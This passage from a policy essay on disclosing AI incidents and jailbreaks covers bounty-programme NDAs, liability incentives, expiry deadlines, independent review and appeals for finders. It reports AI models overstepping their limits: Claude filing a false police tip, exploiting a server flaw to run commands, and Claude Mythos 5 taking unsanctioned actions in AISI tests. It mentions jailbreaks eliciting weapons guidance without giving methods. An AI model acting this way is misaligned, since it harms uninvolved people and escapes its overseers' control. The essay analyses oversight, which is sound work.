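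Even so, nine days is a long time to leave a false tip in police records. In July, Anthropic notified the affected organisations within three days of identifying the intrusions. Telling the police would not have helped an attacker, and if the tip had reached a detective, an early call could have stopped somebody from pursuing it. A company should therefore have a separate, much shorter deadline for telling the people affected, however long it takes to write the public account.

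That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups the tip with other cases, including some in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It names none of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. The first reason makes sense for a server with a flaw but hardly applies to the police form, since anyone can send a false tip. The police also confirmed their involvement publicly.

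Publishing the lesson for other developers is also harmless. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Another company running similar tests could correct its own instructions the same afternoon after reading this.

### When "security" hides embarrassment

A developer that asks a finder to keep quiet may be protecting its users, its reputation or both. What it still wants to keep secret after the fix is one way to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements with no end date in their paid programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic also has a much more open programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

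| | Anthropic's weapons programme | OpenAI's weapons programme | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| When the finder can publish | With Anthropic's consent | With OpenAI's consent | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Can the finder tell other affected developers? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

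Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its hacking ability, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. Another plausible explanation is that a published cyberattack method also helps defenders repair their systems, while a jailbreak for biological weapons doesn't. This could justify keeping prompts and harmful answers secret permanently, but not stopping a finder from saying, after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

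Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this compromise. The NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a limited embargo. They could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Now, a finder whose jailbreak works on three companies' models may be unable to warn the other two after signing an agreement with one of them.

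Strict non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) can also lead to the public disclosure they are meant to prevent, because some finders refuse to sign, have no other safe channel and post their jailbreaks on social media. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their reports. One commenter who worked on such problems thought the NDA was "a lot to ask", though forum comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away.

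At other companies, finders struggle to reach anybody. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, using the email address its bounty programme gave for reports about models. The jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated response. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing more can't know whether publishing the details would still be dangerous.

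Google says it does not accept jailbreaks in its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could use them to flag a bad answer but not to explain the method that produced it. They also dispute that fixing jailbreaks requires such efforts, because some techniques can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Google could still be right that the next class will get through, but even if repair is slow, that is a poor reason to refuse reports.

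Both authors stand to benefit from better channels, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Their account of developers' motives therefore deserves some caution, though anyone can check the contract terms they quote.

### Who pays for openness?

Companies usually understand their own failures best, but McGregor argues that they have a legal reason not to write them down. People who sue over a product have to show that it harmed them, and a careful account of what went wrong and why would help them if a court made the company hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 more lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Instead of recording incidents, many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports,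 which contain some of the same information but don't describe an event as harm.

Miles Brundage and colleagues described a broader version of the problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). A company that shares an incident bears the cost, while the public and other developers get much of the benefit. Suppose six developers have one incident each, and publishing an incident costs its developer 10 units in lawsuits and bad press but saves each of the other five 4 units. If everybody publishes, each developer gains 20 units and loses 10, so all six are better off than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each developer can avoid losing 10 units by keeping its own incident secret, so six companies acting separately may publish nothing.

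The two arguments suggest different remedies. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share incidents through common channels, with a trusted third party to collect private information and remove the company's name. This reduces what a company loses by sharing, but the company still does better by staying silent unless it loses nothing or gets something in return. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' legal risk. That should make each company's own products safer, but it doesn't help the other five developers and could make it harder for an injured person to prove a case.

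After an aviation accident, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report, including its conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can still use the investigators' purely factual reports. A similar compromise for AI could protect a company's voluntary analysis of an incident without hiding what happened to the victim.

A general limit on liability is riskier, because it also weakens a company's reason to prevent harm. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI later withdrew its support. Protection conditional on prompt reporting would be easier to defend, because the public would get something in exchange.

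Because of the same legal problem, McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents and broaden their collections once they have experience. Product safety data is much more contentious than security data. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and distribute information about dangerous products, and companies still contest that authority.

If only security incidents receive confidential treatment, companies will want to label other incidents as security incidents too. McGregor asks governments to label security incident data explicitly, which would help if an official also checks each label. The false police tip, for example, involved no attacker, so a company should not be able to keep it confidential by labeling it a security incident.

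### Checks on the decision to withhold

The simplest safeguard is to have withholding expire automatically, so that anyone who wants more secrecy has to ask for it. CERT/CC, Project Zero and, for flaws in applications, 0DIN already do this. Project Zero's record is encouraging, since developers meet its deadline for nearly all the flaws it reports, and research on patching speed is encouraging too. But this evidence comes from software that can be patched. For a record that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the expiry date should trigger a review rather than publication, because otherwise a missed email could release the record by accident.

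Expiry also fails if nobody enforces it, so a public count of withheld records is useful. VulnCheck found overdue reports on Anthropic's dashboard, which shows that a count lets outsiders notice delays. It is weaker evidence that noticing them helps, because Anthropic then took months to set a new deadline. The US government counts only the vulnerabilities it discloses, so outsiders can't tell what share of the ones it knows about those are.

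Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the number and severity of jailbreaks found in each model and how long each developer took to fix them. Readers would need to know how much testing produced these numbers, since the developer that searches hardest will probably find the most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to reveal how much its members use the agreement.

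Requiring written reasons makes it harder to withhold something out of habit. The Cyber Resilience Act requires them from European authorities that delay sharing a report, but that duty is too new to judge. Anthropic published its reasons in October, which let readers see that the security reason didn't apply to the police form. An editor should give a separate reason for each missing detail. "Security" alone is too vague to check, so the reason should be specific, such as "the server still has the flaw", which somebody with access can confirm and which stops being true once the server is fixed.

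Independent review is the best check on reasons for withholding that the public can't see. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement giving METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess its models' behaviour and to publish the terms and scope of their work. The clearest benefit so far is that Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had begun its investigation.

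These reviewers examine what the models did, not whether a company was right to withhold something. The developers also chose them and can limit their access. A database would do better to appoint a reviewer who can read any withheld record and publicly report disagreements with the editor without revealing the details.

Government evaluators can provide another check. The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report on 4 August after Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so readers could compare the two accounts immediately. The institute was independent of Anthropic, but it was involved in the incident because it had run the tests.

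A finder who thinks a developer has wrongly dismissed or buried a report needs somewhere to appeal. In ordinary software, a finder can take a dispute to CERT/CC. For AI, appeals are more developed in proposals than in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert judge disputed jailbreaks against published criteria. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and each refusal would appear in public statistics. This would expose a pattern of self-serving decisions, though it would not force a company to act. Users should be able to appeal too, so a withheld record needs at least a public placeholder to let them know it exists.

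None of these checks will help if the finder is afraid to report. Looking for harmful outputs often breaks a developer's terms of use, and a company's promise not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks if its programme excludes them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy reduces the risk of prosecution, but it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Research into a chatbot's biased or dangerous answers also may not count as security research.

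Transluce's exception for companies that don't protect researchers gives those companies some reason to start protecting them. There is little direct evidence on how many more reports legal protection produces, partly because people who don't report leave no record. A developer could easily test this by promising to protect anyone who reports a jailbreak in good faith, then publishing how many reports it received before and after the promise.
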